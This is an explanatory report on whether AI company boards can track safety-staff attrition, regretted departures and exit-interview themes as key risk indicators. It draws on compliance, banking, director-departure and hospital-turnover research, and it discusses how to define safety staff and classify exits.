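# Safety-staff departures and exit interviews as risk indicators for AI company boards

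## What a board would be measuring, and why

Safety staff are the people at an AI company whose main job is to prevent harm from its AI models. This report covers those at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When a safety employee resigns, outsiders often take it as a warning about conditions inside the company. The company's directors can also see personnel records, which they could use to calculate a figure to track each quarter.

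Safety staff do several kinds of work. Alignment researchers study how to make a model reliably do what people intend, and how to detect when it does something else. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer networks or copying themselves to other machines. Engineers build safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon. Someone also has to report the results to executives, regulators or the public, and to investigate when a safeguard fails.

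*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026, describes jobs of this sort. Korbak worked on keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for humans to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluation group, during an incident investigation. Wang co-led the safety-case programme, which produced structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni worked on tests for misalignment, which is when a model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

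### Why directors might want a figure

A board supervises the executives and can replace them, but it meets only a few times a year and hears mostly from the people it supervises. Some boards are also responsible for more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a planned stock-market listing, the company must balance its stockholders' interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect a majority of the board.

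Directors with duties like these have reason to want evidence that does not come from management. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI publicly gave reassurances that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Executives who do this may well reassure their directors in the same way.

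Safety staff are an obvious second source. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety, Korbak and colleagues wrote that people in their line of work "see risks before anyone else". They had an interest in saying so, since they were disputing their own dismissals, but the people who run the tests do see the results first. A letter from three people who have already left is a late and haphazard way for a committee to hear from them. A departure figure would arrive on schedule and take little work to produce, since the company already records who joins and leaves. Executives would also find it harder to soften than a narrative report.

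### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a figure that risk managers track over time because a change in it may show that a risk is rising. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, says in its guidance paper *Key Risk Indicators* (2010) that almost any data can serve as a risk indicator if it has an explicit link to the risk. For instance, a rise in customer complaints makes it more likely that something is wrong in the process that serves those customers. An indicator is "key" if it tracks an especially important risk, tracks a risk especially well, or ideally does both. The paper's examples include staff turnover, which banks have long used as an indicator.

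Indicators can be leading or lagging. In a restaurant, the refrigerator's temperature is a leading indicator, because if it rises, the owner can act before anyone eats spoiled food. The number of customers who fall ill is a lagging indicator, because it measures harm that has already happened.

A resignation can be both a lagging and a leading indicator. It comes after the problems that drove the person out, perhaps after months of refused requests, but it may come before an accident with a model. A board that tracks departures is betting on that early warning. The mechanism is plausible, but departures have not been shown to precede accidents.

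People in different roles can also use the same number to measure different things. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of a trading firm that counts transactions its counterparties have not yet confirmed. Dealers use the count to measure their own errors, and the department that settles the trades uses it to measure the risk that settlement will fail. Similarly, the head of personnel will read a departure rate as a measure of how well the company keeps its people, while a safety committee has to ask what the departures imply about harm from the models. The institute also warns that indicators give only a partial picture and cannot replace a proper assessment of risks and controls. A high departure rate is therefore a reason for directors to ask further questions.

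### Information and lost capacity

A departure can matter to a board both because it may provide information about the company and because it removes someone who was doing safety work.

The standard vocabulary for departures comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. At a frontier developer, voice might be an objection in a meeting about releasing a model, or a report through a formal channel. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* provides one such channel. It lists AI safety concerns as a category separate from misconduct and prohibits retaliation. If a researcher who has used these routes then resigns, one reading is that voice had stopped working.

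Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they are the ones who would have complained most effectively. If he is right, a run of exits can reduce complaints without making a company safer, because fewer people are left to object.

After several safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, made a strong form of the case that such departures are evidence about a company. Someone who believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and who works at a leading developer, has the best models to study, ample resources and a good position from which to raise the alarm. Salib argued that leaving makes sense for such a person only if the company has plainly stopped supporting safety work. Salib rejected the alternative explanation, that the work had become unnecessary and its leaders were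 clinging to relevance, because researchers of that calibre could have moved to equally well-paid work on making the models more capable.

The argument assumes that researchers lose something they value by leaving. If a rival developer offers equally good models and more computing power for safety research, a resignation may show only that the rival made a better offer. Directors would still want to know that, but it is a weaker signal than the one Salib described. The argument also applies better to senior researchers who can choose between jobs than to a junior engineer whose partner has found work in another city.

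Staff who stay may be worried too, so a departure rate of zero would not show a board that its safety staff were content. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that on September 9, 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Colleagues who had not resigned agreed with him in public. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 percent and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that concern rises with seniority. All three held much the same view of the danger, but a departure rate would have counted only Coxon, and only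 if the company classed him as safety staff.

Lost capacity is simpler because it doesn't depend on why people leave. Suppose four people at a company know how to test a model for help with biological weapons, and two leave within a month, one in protest and one to look after a sick parent. The next model is due in eight weeks, and a replacement takes six months to find and train. The remaining two must do the work of four, or the company must delay the release or test less.

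An employee who is dismissed has not chosen exit, so the dismissal is little evidence of whether that person had given up on voice, but their work still stops. Other staff may also draw conclusions from a dismissal. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is the dismissed employees' own account, and a board would want to check it with the staff who remain.

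### Three candidate indicators

A board might use the attrition rate, which is departures divided by average headcount. If a company employs an average of 60 safety staff over a year and nine of them leave, its attrition rate is 9/60, or 15%.

Regretted attrition, the narrowest candidate measure, counts only voluntary exits by people the company wanted to keep. If six of the nine qualify, the rate is 6/60, or 10%. This measure isolates the most damaging losses, but someone has to decide which exits count. The rule for deciding has to be set before anyone resigns, because a manager who has quarrelled with a researcher may otherwise claim afterwards that the company never much wanted to keep them. The figure also leaves out dismissals, so the board needs to see those alongside it.

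A board can also compare the safety staff's departure rate with that of a comparator team, a group in the same company with similar seniority, length of service and job market. If 15% of safety staff and 14% of the comparator team left in the year, the cause is probably something that affected both groups, such as rivals offering higher pay. If the comparator team lost only 5%, safety staff left at three times its rate, and the board should ask what was different about their situation. The comparison can rule out some ordinary explanations, but it doesn't show which of the remaining ones is right.

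To learn why people leave, a board needs the themes from exit interviews, which are structured conversations or questionnaires with people who are leaving or have left. Someone sorts the answers into a fixed list of reasons and counts how often each recurs. If five of nine leavers say management never delivered the computing power it promised, the directors have a specific claim to check against the company's records. Of the three indicators, this is the only one that records reasons. It is also the most vulnerable to tact, since people who want a good reference may cite something harmless, such as the commute, instead of criticizing the company.

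Some difficulties affect every indicator the board could pick. Safety teams are small, so two more resignations at the invented company would raise its attrition rate from 15% to 18%, and two resignations can easily happen by chance. People leave for mixed reasons, which even their colleagues often don't know. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, could only tell Fortune (2024) that he suspected others had left for reasons like his own. Attrition rates are departures divided by headcount, so when a company hires fast, its rate can fall even in a year when more people leave.

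### Published figures and outside ratings

A limited search found no frontier developer that publishes any of these indicators for its safety staff. Outside estimates exist for whole workforces. *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* (Jackson, 2025) reports researchers' finding that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. A company-wide rate can hide heavy losses in one group. If safety staff had made up a tenth of those hires, Anthropic could have lost half its safety staff and still reached 80% by keeping 83% of everyone else.

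One outside rating, the Future of Life Institute's index, counts "departures linked to safety governance" as evidence. They are one of six kinds of evidence under its indicator on reporting culture and whistleblowing, which is one of 37 indicators in six domains. The other five are whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, signals from leadership, outside evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak, and leaks. The evidence is presented as short narratives. OpenAI's entry, for example, describes a past culture marked by "safety-driven resignations" but gives no count or rate. The expert reviewers then give each company a single grade for the whole governance domain and weigh its indicators as they see fit, so a reader cannot tell how much any departure affected a grade. The only percentage in the institute's notes on good practice is for an anonymous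 survey, in which at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

The institute could not easily have calculated a departure rate, because it lacks the headcounts. Its survey asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety research teams. Five of the nine companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI listed subteams and named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke for safety systems and Mia Glaese for alignment. The index came out in July 2026, the same month that *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president. An outsider tracking OpenAI's safety staff between editions of the index would first have to work out who still belonged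 to that group.

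## How other industries use staff turnover as a warning sign

Most large companies have control functions, such as compliance, internal audit and risk management, that check on the rest of the company. Safety staff at a frontier developer do a similar job. Prosecutors and bank supervisors have been interested in turnover among control staff for years, and researchers have tested whether turnover predicts trouble in companies and hospitals.

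### What prosecutors ask about compliance staff

When US prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, how large a penalty to seek and what obligations to impose, they consider how well its compliance programme worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists the questions they use, including one about "the turnover rate for compliance and relevant control function personnel". The department included that question in the first version, in February 2017, and kept it in the September 2024 revision.

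Prosecutors' question about compliance staff turnover appears under the heading "Seniority and Stature". They also ask how compliance compares with other important functions in pay, rank, resources and access to decision-makers. They ask how the company responded when compliance staff raised concerns, and whether it ever stopped or changed a deal because of those concerns. The questions are meant to distinguish a working programme from one that exists only on paper. High turnover is a possible sign of the second kind, since compliance staff may leave if nobody listens to their objections.

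The department doesn't name a rate that would be too high, and it says its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula. Suppose two companies each lose four of their 20 compliance officers in a year. At one, a competitor opened an office nearby and offered all four more money. At the other, three of the four had objected to payments to a foreign agent, and the head of sales had overruled them. Both have a turnover rate of 20%, but a prosecutor who also asked the questions listed near the one on turnover would think much worse of the second company.

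Several of those questions would suit an AI company's board with little change. Prosecutors ask whether the company denied compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds. They ask whether its technology for finding market opportunities is out of proportion to its technology for managing risk, which at a frontier developer would be a question about computing power. They also ask whether the control staff's level of experience has changed over time, which a turnover rate doesn't measure. If five new graduates replace five veterans, the rate shows five departures and the headcount shows no change, but neither shows how much experience the team has lost.

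The precedent is limited because prosecutors put these questions to companies already under criminal investigation, and no company has to calculate the rate in advance. The questions also concern compliance with the law, but much of what safety staff try to prevent isn't a crime. A prosecutor might not regard an alignment team as a control function.

### How banks treat turnover

In 2003, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets standards for international banks, listed employee turnover as a possible early warning of losses, alongside rapid growth, new products and system downtime. Its current guidelines, *Operational risk* (2026), don't mention turnover. They say that banks often develop early-warning metrics, that an effective metric has a clear link to a particular risk or control, and that banks should have enough staff to maintain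 their technical expertise. A bank can still use turnover as an indicator, but it has to explain for itself how turnover is linked to a particular risk or control.

The Institute of Operational Risk suggests that staff turnover may be linked to staff shortages, process errors and fraud. Shortages follow directly from departures, and errors become more likely when newcomers do unfamiliar work. The link with fraud could run either way, because inexperienced staff may miss it and experienced staff may leave after noticing it. At a frontier AI developer, rough equivalents might be a depleted team skipping a test, a new evaluator misreading a result, and a researcher resigning after learning that executives had misrepresented a result.

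The institute is cautious about comparisons between organisations, because few face the same mix of risks. A board that knew the typical annual turnover of risk staff at banks would therefore know little about what was normal for an alignment team. The institute also notes that frequent measurement may show only small changes, in which case the longer trend matters more. At the invented company with 60 safety staff and nine departures a year, a monthly report would show no departures or one in most months.

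In an update of its 2010 paper, the Institute of Operational Risk adds that directors can use an indicator to see whether the company is within its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided in advance to accept. Few boards will have decided how many safety-staff departures they would accept, and they would have to do so before setting a threshold.

### What companies have to disclose

Investors have asked for turnover figures too, with limited success. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring companies to describe their workforce in their filings, including the number of people they employ and any workforce measures they focus on in managing the business, where these are material. The rule mentions retention as an example of what such measures might address, but the SEC chose not to make every company report a turnover rate. A listed AI developer whose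 board began using the attrition rate of its safety staff to manage the business might therefore have to consider whether to disclose it.

The 2018 edition of ISO 30414, a voluntary international standard for workforce reporting, includes the overall turnover rate, the voluntary turnover rate, voluntary turnover in critical positions and the reasons people leave. Voluntary turnover in critical positions is close to what a safety committee would want, provided the company counts safety roles as critical.

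Anthropic filed its prospectus with the SEC on October 26, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that the company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. The article also gives personnel expenses and revenue per employee, but no attrition rate, which nobody can work out from headcounts alone. Anthropic could have grown by 4,360 people by hiring 4,360 and losing none, or by hiring 4,860 and losing 500.

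The main rules written for frontier developers don't call for turnover data either. Companies can voluntarily use the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its measure on risk culture gives signs of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Another measure calls for companies to give the people responsible for managing severe risks adequate resources, including staff. Neither measure mentions turnover among those people.

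California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also omits turnover. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for employees to report serious dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Directors therefore get regular information about what Hirschman calls voice (employees raising concerns) but not about exit (employees leaving). A board could ask for departure figures on the same schedule and read the two together, since four resignations in a quarter with no reports would be more worrying than either fact alone.

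### Whether turnover predicts trouble

Departures may damage an organisation, but a failing organisation also drives people away, so researchers studying whether turnover predicts trouble have to deal with reverse causation. A board can use departures as a warning sign in both cases, as long as they come before the trouble is obvious. But its response should depend on the cause. If the trouble comes from lost capacity, the company should quickly replace the people who left or slow down. If people leave because they know about a problem, hiring replacements won't help, and the board needs to find out what they knew.

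The broadest evidence concerns company profits. Li, Lourie, Nekrasov and colleagues (2022), in *Employee Turnover and Firm Performance*, estimated turnover at a large sample of US public companies from employees' online profiles. Companies with higher turnover had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth in the following quarter. The relationship disappeared where turnover was low, which suggests that some departures do no harm. Higher turnover came before the weaker results, as a warning sign should, but employees may have left because business was already weakening. Salespeople, for example, can see orders fall months before the accounts show it.

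In *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns*, Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2021) used employees' CVs to track who joined and left public companies. They found that the flows of ordinary employees predicted later share returns, and concluded that people's decisions to join or leave reflected information about future earnings that investors had not yet taken into account. This is encouraging for a board because most of these employees were not executives. However, the evidence is about earnings, which many employees can judge from their own work, while fewer people can judge whether a model is dangerous.

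The relationship is also weak. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined 110 independent samples and found an average correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance. Higher turnover went with slightly worse performance, and statistically explained about 2% of the variation in it. The correlation was −0.15 for voluntary departures and only −0.01 for dismissals, which is a reason to report the two separately. However, most of the dismissals were probably for poor work, so the dismissal figure would not apply to a company that dismissed researchers for raising concerns.

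### People who leave because they know something

Compliance and risk officers would be the closest match for safety staff, but researchers know more about finance chiefs and directors, whose departures US public companies have to announce.

The most useful test for a board is *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017), which examines unexpected departures from US companies by independent directors, meaning board members who don't work for the company. After these departures, the companies performed worse and were more likely to restate their earnings, face shareholder lawsuits and suffer a very large fall in share price. One explanation is that the company had lost a good supervisor, and another is that the director saw trouble coming and left.

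To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers looked at directors who died in office. A death deprives the company of the director's work, as a resignation does, but it has nothing to do with what the director knew. If losing a director caused the trouble, companies should also have suffered after deaths. The evidence better fitted the explanation that directors left because they expected bad news.

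The evidence from independent directors is the strongest support for treating a resignation as information, but they are an unusual group. They work part time and share their duties, so a company loses little capacity when one of them leaves. They also see confidential accounts, and in a scandal they can lose their reputation and their seats on other boards. A safety researcher may see equally sensitive test results, but has less to fear from staying and gets more job offers that have nothing to do with the company's problems.

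A finance chief's departure may come before misconduct. Feng, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2011), in *Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?*, compared US companies that had manipulated their accounts with similar companies that had not. The finance chiefs at the manipulating companies had no greater financial incentive than their counterparts elsewhere, but their chief executives had more to gain and more power than those at the other companies. The researchers concluded that the finance chiefs had given in to pressure. If so, a finance chief who refuses may resign or lose the job, and the chief executive can then look for someone more compliant. The board would see one departure and a well-qualified successor before any misconduct took place. The same could happen with a head of safety who refused to approve a release.

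### People whose absence does harm

Hospitals offer better evidence on lost capacity, because they employ many people in similar jobs and count the harm to patients.

*Nurse and Doctor Turnover and Patient Outcomes in NHS Acute Trusts in England* (Moscelli, Mello, Sayli and colleagues, 2024) followed English public hospitals for nine years, covering about 236,000 nurses, 41,800 senior doctors and 8.1 million patients. When nurse turnover was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, about 35 more patients per 100,000 admissions died within 30 days. The same difference in senior doctor turnover was associated with about 14 more deaths. The study was observational, so part of the association could come from hospitals where conditions were worsening for both patients and staff.

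Antwi and Bowblis (2018) accounted for reverse causation in *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality in Nursing Homes*, a study of homes in California. Nurses are less likely to quit when other jobs are scarce, so a rise in local unemployment lowers turnover for reasons unrelated to how well a home is run. Using only these changes in turnover, the researchers estimated that an increase of ten percentage points led inspectors to find 2.2 more deficiencies per inspection, a rise of about 19%. A simple comparison of turnover and deficiencies would have put the rise at about 1%.

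The method depends on unemployment affecting care only through turnover, which may not be quite true, since a home can also hire better nurses when jobs are scarce. The result is still good evidence that departures can themselves do harm. It also shows that a simple correlation can understate the damage as well as overstate it.

Some of the harm from staff turnover comes from disruption to the team. *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment* (Bartel, Beaulieu, Phibbs and colleagues, 2014) measured how long patients stayed in nursing units in a large US hospital system. When experienced nurses left, stays lengthened by more than the loss of their skills could explain. The arrival of new hires and temporary nurses was also disruptive. A safety team may therefore work less well for a while even if it replaces departing staff promptly.

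Zero turnover isn't necessarily ideal. *Impact of Nursing Unit Turnover on Patient Outcomes in Hospitals* (Bae, Mark and Fried, 2010) compared 268 nursing units in 141 US hospitals. Units with low turnover had fewer patient falls than units with none, although units with moderate turnover learned less as a group. Newcomers may notice things their colleagues have stopped seeing. Similarly, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's list of traditional controls for banks includes a rule that staff spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties, which gives someone else a chance to notice irregularities in their work.

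### What carries over to a safety team

Both explanations for the link between turnover and trouble could apply to a safety team of 20 to 100 people. Like company directors, its members see information that few others see, in their case test results rather than accounts. Like nurses, they do daily work that stops when they leave. The lost capacity may matter even more than in a hospital, because a hospital can hire another nurse with the same licence, but the person who built a test for dangerous capabilities may be the only one who fully understands it.

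Like the manager of a single hospital ward, an AI company's safety committee has too little data to measure the effects of turnover as precisely as the hospital research did. Moscelli and colleagues could detect 35 additional deaths per 100,000 admissions because they had data on millions of patients. On a ward with 1,000 admissions a year, the same effect would mean one additional death about every three years, which the manager couldn't distinguish from chance.

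A weak indicator should change a board's estimate of risk only slightly, as an invented example shows. Suppose a serious safety failure follows one year in ten. High turnover occurs in 30% of the years before a failure, but also in 20% of the years that no failure follows. Out of 100 years, ten precede a failure, and three of those have high turnover. Of the other 90 years, 18 have high turnover. Failures therefore follow three of the 21 high-turnover years, so seeing high turnover raises the chance of a failure from 10% to about 14%. That increase would hardly justify cancelling a release, but it would justify directors spending a few hours interviewing the people who left.

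The workforces differ as well. At least 82% of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, based on headcounts that EconoTimes reported. If its safety teams grew at a similar pace, they were constantly absorbing newcomers and would have experienced the disruption that Bartel and colleagues found even if nobody left.

The main advantage other industries have over AI developers is that they record what goes wrong. Hospitals record falls and deaths. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, many banks keep a dataset of operational failures, including near misses, and use it to develop their metrics. A frontier developer has had few serious accidents to compare with its departures, but it could log smaller failures, such as a test that the team skipped before a release, a safeguard that users got around, or a safety report that arrived after the decision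 it was meant to inform. After several years, the board could check whether these failures became more common after people left. Until then, it can do what US prosecutors do and read the turnover rate alongside the record of which concerns safety staff raised and how the company responded.

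## Deciding who counts as safety staff and which departures count

The invented company with 60 safety staff and nine departures had an attrition rate of 15%, but that figure depends on who counts as safety staff and what counts as a departure. Under other reasonable definitions, the same events could give a rate of 8% or 48%. A company should therefore write down its definitions before the year begins and keep them fixed. Otherwise directors can't tell whether a change in the rate reflects a real change at the company or a different way of counting.

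### Who counts as safety staff

One definition of safety staff is people whose main job is to prevent harm from the company's AI models. This includes a researcher who tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but not a salesperson. The definition doesn't make clear whether to count a security engineer who guards the files that make up a model, or a product engineer who spends two days a week on a misuse filter.

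California's SB 53 has the same problem. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a law, and defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that this could cover a large share of a developer's employees, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident and everyone in information security helps to prevent theft. Read narrowly, the definition could cover only the safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. A company can avoid this uncertainty in its own definition by listing the hard cases and stating whether each counts. For example, it could include security engineers who protect models but exclude those who protect payroll systems.

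It also has to decide whether to count contractors. LawAI notes that frontier developers often use them to evaluate models and to attack models in search of weaknesses, yet SB 53 leaves them out. The introduction to ISO/TS 30421, an international specification for measuring turnover, defines turnover as the share of employees, contractors and temporary workers who leave over a period (reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Human Resource Management*, 2024). For a safety committee, a separate count of contractors works better. A contractor whose six-month contract runs out hasn't resigned, so a combined rate would rise every time a testing project ended. But if the company left contractors out altogether, directors might not notice that half its testers had gone.

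### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest rule is to count everyone on a written list of teams, such as alignment, evaluations and safeguards. Personnel records already show who belongs to which team, so the count takes little work and an auditor can repeat it. But the company can change the count by reorganising. When it dissolves a team, the members drop out of the headcount without leaving the company, and if they resign a month later, their departures don't count. OpenAI has dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, and the merger of safety and research that Stan reported in July 2026 would have made even the list of teams hard to keep up to date. The rule also misses safety engineers who work in product teams.

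A company can instead count everyone who spends at least half their working time on safety, whichever team they belong to. If it dissolves a team, only the people whose work changes drop out of the count. If it spreads safety work across its product teams, the people doing that work stay in the count only if they still spend at least half their time on it. For example, if ten full-time safety engineers hand their work to 40 product engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on it, the count falls from ten to zero even though the amount of work is the same.

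Counting fractions of people would solve that, since 40 people who each spend a quarter of their time on safety would count as ten. But few directors would know how to interpret a report that 3.25 people had resigned. Both methods also depend on rough estimates of time. Some research serves both safety and product development, and an engineer whose safety share slips from 55% to 45% could fall below the cutoff for safety staff without noticing. A manager who expected a resignation could also lower the person's recorded share beforehand. The company can limit this by setting everyone's share twice a year, using both the employee's and the manager's estimates, and applying the last recorded figure to anyone who leaves.

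A roster takes more work to set up, but reorganizations are less likely to distort the count. On January 1, the company lists the roles that matter most to safety and the person in each, and it follows those people until December 31. Anyone on the list who leaves the company counts as a departure, even if the company dissolved their team in March and moved them to advertising. A roster can include safety engineers in product teams if the company lists their roles.

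ISO's *Human resource management* (2025), the final draft of the second edition of ISO 30414, defines a critical position as a job role with a direct and significant impact on the organisation's outcomes. It adds that a role isn't critical just because it is difficult to fill. For a safety roster, the relevant outcome would be whether the company can find and prevent dangerous behaviour in its models. The person who runs the tests for cyberattack capabilities would qualify, and so might a little-known engineer who maintains the software that runs those tests.

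A frozen roster leaves out people hired after January 1, which matters at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose workforce more than quintupled in 21 months. The company can report departures among new hires separately. Each new roster can also leave out people who recently moved out of safety work. If the company moves ten researchers to other work in December and leaves them off January's list, nobody will count their resignations in February. The company should keep people on the list for twelve months after they leave safety work.

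None of these rules would reliably catch a researcher outside the safety staff who resigns over safety. Directors will want to know when someone publicly resigns for that reason, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, whatever the person's job was. But the departure doesn't belong in the safety-staff departure rate. Suppose the company employs 500 other researchers and one of them resigns over safety. Adding that person to the nine departures among 60 safety staff would raise the rate from 15% to almost 17%, even though the tenth person came from the other 500. The company should describe such resignations individually, next to the rate.

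The roster is the best basis for a board's main figure, because executives can't alter it by reorganising halfway through the year. The count based on working time is a useful second figure. If it falls while the roster stays intact, the company still employs its safety specialists but has given them other work.

### Voluntary departures, transfers and leave

Many exits fall somewhere between leaving voluntarily for another job and being laid off. A 2021 Seattle Times investigation, which The Columbian carried, described how Amazon gave some employees it considered poor performers a choice between a buyout and another attempt to improve. Those who took the buyout chose to leave, but only after the company had begun pressing them to go.

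In *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, Campion (1991) treated voluntariness as a scale, with a better job offer at one end, a layoff at the other and agreed separations in the middle. Campion asked supervisors and former employees at a university to rate how voluntary each departure had been. The two groups' ratings were related but not interchangeable. The university's forms classed departures over dissatisfaction with a supervisor as voluntary, but both groups rated them as less voluntary than other departures. A safety researcher who resigns after a long dispute with a research director might fall into the same category.

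A scale of how voluntary each exit was is too fine for a count of nine people, so the company needs a rule that classes exits as either voluntary or involuntary. One option is to treat an exit as involuntary if the company asked the person to go, paid them to go or had already begun a formal process to remove them, and as voluntary otherwise. Under this rule, a researcher who resigns because the company dissolved their team has left voluntarily, and the record should mention the reorganisation. Deaths and the planned end of fixed-term contracts belong in neither group.

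The board's report lists involuntary exits on a separate line, because a count of voluntary departures alone would have left out OpenAI's dismissals of safety researchers in October 2026.

Internal transfers out of safety work are harder to classify. Under ISO/TS 30421, turnover means leaving the organisation, so a researcher who moves from alignment to advertising doesn't count. For a safety committee, though, the loss of capacity is much the same as with a resignation. What the committee can learn from a transfer is different, because the person may have asked to move, for reasons ranging from interest in other work to despair about the safety team, or an executive may have ordered it. It is best to report transfers separately, record who asked for each one, and also give a combined rate for everyone who leaves safety work.

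Transfers into safety work also need their own line. If 20 researchers leave the alignment team and 20 product engineers join the evaluations team, safety headcount stays the same, but nobody has replaced the alignment researchers. An account of attrition measurement from SHRM, a professional body for human-resources managers, describes a scorecard that shows monthly exits, hires and transfers for each group that management considers important.

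Long leave isn't a departure, and Campion's study excluded it, but it can delay when a departure is recorded. A researcher who starts six months of unpaid leave in October and resigns in April will appear in the following year's figures, although they stopped working in October. The company can date every departure from the person's last day of work, and revise the earlier figure if someone on leave doesn't come back. While people are still on leave, the company can show directors how many have been away for more than three months.

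If someone resigns in March and returns in September, the departure should stay in the record and the return should count as a hire. The company went without that person's work for six months, and the return doesn't change the reasons for the resignation. A researcher who withdraws a resignation before the last working day hasn't left, but a director might still want to ask why they changed their mind.

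### What "regretted" means

Companies use "regretted attrition" to mean several different things, the broadest being any resignation. People Matters' *Should we measure attrition in terms of regret?*, a post on a human-resources site, criticizes most companies for counting every resignation as regretted, whether or not they were sorry to lose the person. Internal Amazon documents described in Engadget's *Amazon’s attrition costs $8 billion annually according to leaked documents* use "regretted" this way and "unregretted" for people the company laid off or fired. But Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon's targets for unregretted attrition can also include people who left voluntarily. A resignation could therefore count as regretted in one Amazon document and unregretted in another.

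Other definitions depend on what the company lost or whom it wanted to keep. ISO/TS 30421 describes regrettable turnover as departures that hurt the company through lost skills and knowledge. The Institute for Corporate Productivity, a research firm whose definitions SHRM reproduced in 2011, counts people whom the company had planned to keep. One of the firm's researchers said that, in practice, companies often use the label loosely to mean employees whom the management team "really cares about". That would be a poor test for safety staff, because their job sometimes includes telling the management team to delay a release.

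The choice of which departures to count can change the turnover rate severalfold. In *Functional Turnover*, Dalton, Krackhardt and Porter (1981) collected seven months of records on 1,389 tellers at 190 branches of a bank, of whom 441 (31.7%) had quit. When they excluded tellers whom supervisors rated inadequate or would rather not rehire, the rate fell to 18.4%. When they counted only those whom supervisors thought it would be hard to replace with someone as good, it fell to 8.8%. Excluding departures that the bank considered unavoidable, such as those for health, education or family reasons, lowered these two rates to 10.0% and 4.3%.

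The bank was worried about its turnover, but the study suggested that much of it did little harm. Directors overseeing AI safety would instead worry that a narrow definition of turnover might leave out losses that mattered. They have particular reason to count "unavoidable" departures, because people may not give their real reasons for leaving. Dalton and colleagues warned that tellers who disliked the job might say they were going back to school, and a safety researcher who wants to avoid a quarrel could similarly cite family.

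The replacement test might also work differently for safety staff. It reduced the count for tellers because most of those who quit were easy to replace. Safety researchers can be much harder to replace, so a definition based on performance alone might understate the loss of someone with average reviews.

### Who should judge, and when

At the bank, supervisors judged departures after the tellers had left. This is convenient, but by then a supervisor may have a reason to play down the loss. *The curious case of the missing regretted attrition*, an essay by the engineering executive Will Larson, observes that companies label far too many departures as non-regretted because people find it comforting to think they never wanted the person anyway. Few colleagues will dispute the label, since the person has left and usually never hears of it.

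Campion's results give some support to that concern. Supervisors tended to see less of a loss when former employees said they had left because of poor supervision, and more of a loss when people left for better pay or a better career. The correlation between leaving over supervision and a low opinion of the leaver was weak (0.20), and some of those employees may have been poor workers who blamed the boss. But if research managers have the same tendency, a label applied afterwards will be least reliable for departures that follow a disagreement, which are the ones a safety committee most needs to understand.

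A performance rating recorded before the employee gave notice is better evidence than a label applied later. The manager wrote it while the employee was still there to object, and often used it to set pay. Directors can also compare the later label with it. When Meta cut about 3,600 people as low performers in 2025, several said their latest reviews had placed them at or above expectations (Lake, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg warned employees to prepare for an 'intense year.'*). These were the employees' own accounts, but anyone with access to the files could have checked them in minutes.

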